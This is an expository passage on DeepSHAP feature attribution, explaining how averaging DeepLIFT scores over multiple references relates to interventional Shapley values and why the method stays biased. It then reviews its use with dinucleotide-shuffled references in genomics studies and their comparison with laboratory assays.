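DeepSHAP connects DeepLIFT's references with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output when only some of the inputs are known. Computing this average exactly is difficult, because the known inputs may carry information about the missing ones. They simplify the problem with two assumptions:

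- If the inputs are independent, one can draw the missing values from the data without considering the known inputs.
- If the model is also linear, one can replace each missing input with its average value.

Under these assumptions, DeepLIFT approximates the desired Shapley values when its reference is the average input. But in a nonlinear model such as the GA detector, an averaged reference can give the wrong total. Chen, Lundberg and Lee therefore score the input against many references and average the scores, as current DeepSHAP software does.

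Their argument for averaging doesn't require a linear model. Let $D$ be a set of references, and let $F_r(S)$ be the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest come from reference $r$. The average output for the set $S$ is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} F_r(S).$$

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these outputs with fixed weights, so it doesn't matter whether we average before or after applying it:

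$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D}\phi_i(r).$$

Here $\phi_i(r)$ is the exact Shapley value of input $i$ with the single reference $r$. The average $\phi_i$ is the interventional Shapley value, which takes the values of missing inputs from the references even if those values don't fit the inputs already present. As with Baseline Shapley, an input that the model ignores gets no credit, but the calculation depends on unrealistic mixtures. For example, a mixture of a DNA sequence and its shuffled copy can contain neighbouring pairs that occur in neither.

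The equation is exact only if each $\phi_i(r)$ is exact, and DeepSHAP replaces these values with DeepLIFT-style scores. At a ReLU it uses Rescale, which is exact for that unit alone. It then combines these local results with the chain rule, and the resulting scores may differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepSHAP as biased but useful because it takes little computation.

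Adding references doesn't remove this bias. For the minimum network at (3, 1), with references (0, 0) and (2, 0), Rescale gives scores of (0, 1) against each reference, so their average is also (0, 1). The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for the first reference and (0, 1) for the second, which average to (0.25, 0.75). More references make DeepSHAP's average more stable, but it can still differ from the exact Shapley average.

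### Shuffled references in recent genomics

Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, use 20 dinucleotide-shuffled references for each sequence. Their network, seq2PRINT, predicts footprints, which are places where a protein or a packed structure of DNA and proteins shields the DNA from an enzyme. For each region, it outputs a score for every combination of position and footprint size. Hu and colleagues add up the scores of interest to get a single output, then calculate its attributions with a modified version of the DeepSHAP code.

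They used TF-MoDISco to group high-scoring stretches into 106 motifs, some of which had no significant match in a database of known motifs. They also used a second network to predict, from the scores around possible binding sites, whether a protein would bind there. This network was more precise than the earlier methods they compared it with.

Hu and colleagues also scrambled the binding sites of the protein CTCF in the input and compared the predicted changes with those seen when researchers removed CTCF from cells. The correlation was 0.93 for the combined pattern over many sites, but the median at individual sites was 0.66. This supports the network's predictions about mutations, but it doesn't directly test the DeepSHAP scores.

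Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ETNet*, used dinucleotide-shuffled references to study enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Their transformer predicts which pairs of enhancers interact. They compared the high-scoring patterns with known motifs and found several specific to particular cell types. They also shuffled parts of the input to look for cooperation between enhancers. In one cell line, 76.7% of pairs appeared to have a larger effect together than separately. Wang and colleagues describe these patterns as hypotheses that need to be tested experimentally, since a network can learn an association without capturing the biological cause.

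### Comparing scores with laboratory measurements

*Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (Movva, Greenside and colleagues, 2019) compared DeepLIFT scores with results from a reporter assay, in which researchers place DNA fragments next to a gene in cells and measure how much RNA the gene produces. The assay tested about 487,000 overlapping fragments from 15,720 regions. Because neighbouring fragments started five letters apart, a statistical method called Sharpr could estimate the effect of individual letters without a neural network.

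Movva and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same data and computed DeepLIFT scores with dinucleotide-shuffled references. They averaged the DeepLIFT and Sharpr scores over the letters of each motif match. Across about 328,000 matches, the correlation between the two was 0.43. It rose to 0.86 when they averaged the scores over all the matches to each of 1,934 motifs. The DeepLIFT scores were therefore much better at identifying which motifs usually affected gene activity than at measuring the effect of a single copy.

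The lower correlation reflects the quality of the assay and the network as well as DeepLIFT's accuracy. The assay was noisy, with an average correlation of 0.40 between repeated measurements, and the network's best correlation with the measured activity was only 0.28. DeepLIFT could explain the network perfectly and still disagree with the laboratory results if the network was wrong. However, both sets of scores came from the same experiment, so shared measurement errors could have made them agree more closely.

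Movva and colleagues predicted the effects of genetic variants by changing single letters in the input instead of using DeepLIFT. This suits the purpose because it directly compares the two versions of a sequence, whereas a DeepLIFT score compares a letter with its reference while the rest of the sequence also differs from the reference. The network predicted the correct direction for 32 of the 40 variants that had statistically significant effects on gene activity in a separate experiment.

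Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend their method for debugging models and finding scientific leads. They are more cautious about high-stakes decisions, because the method does not guarantee implementation invariance and other properties that exact methods have. For such decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

The choice of reference is also unsettled. The 2017 paper listed finding a good reference from data as an open question, and kundajelab still lists it as one. tangermeme uses dinucleotide shuffles by default, but its author doubts that anyone knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate references.
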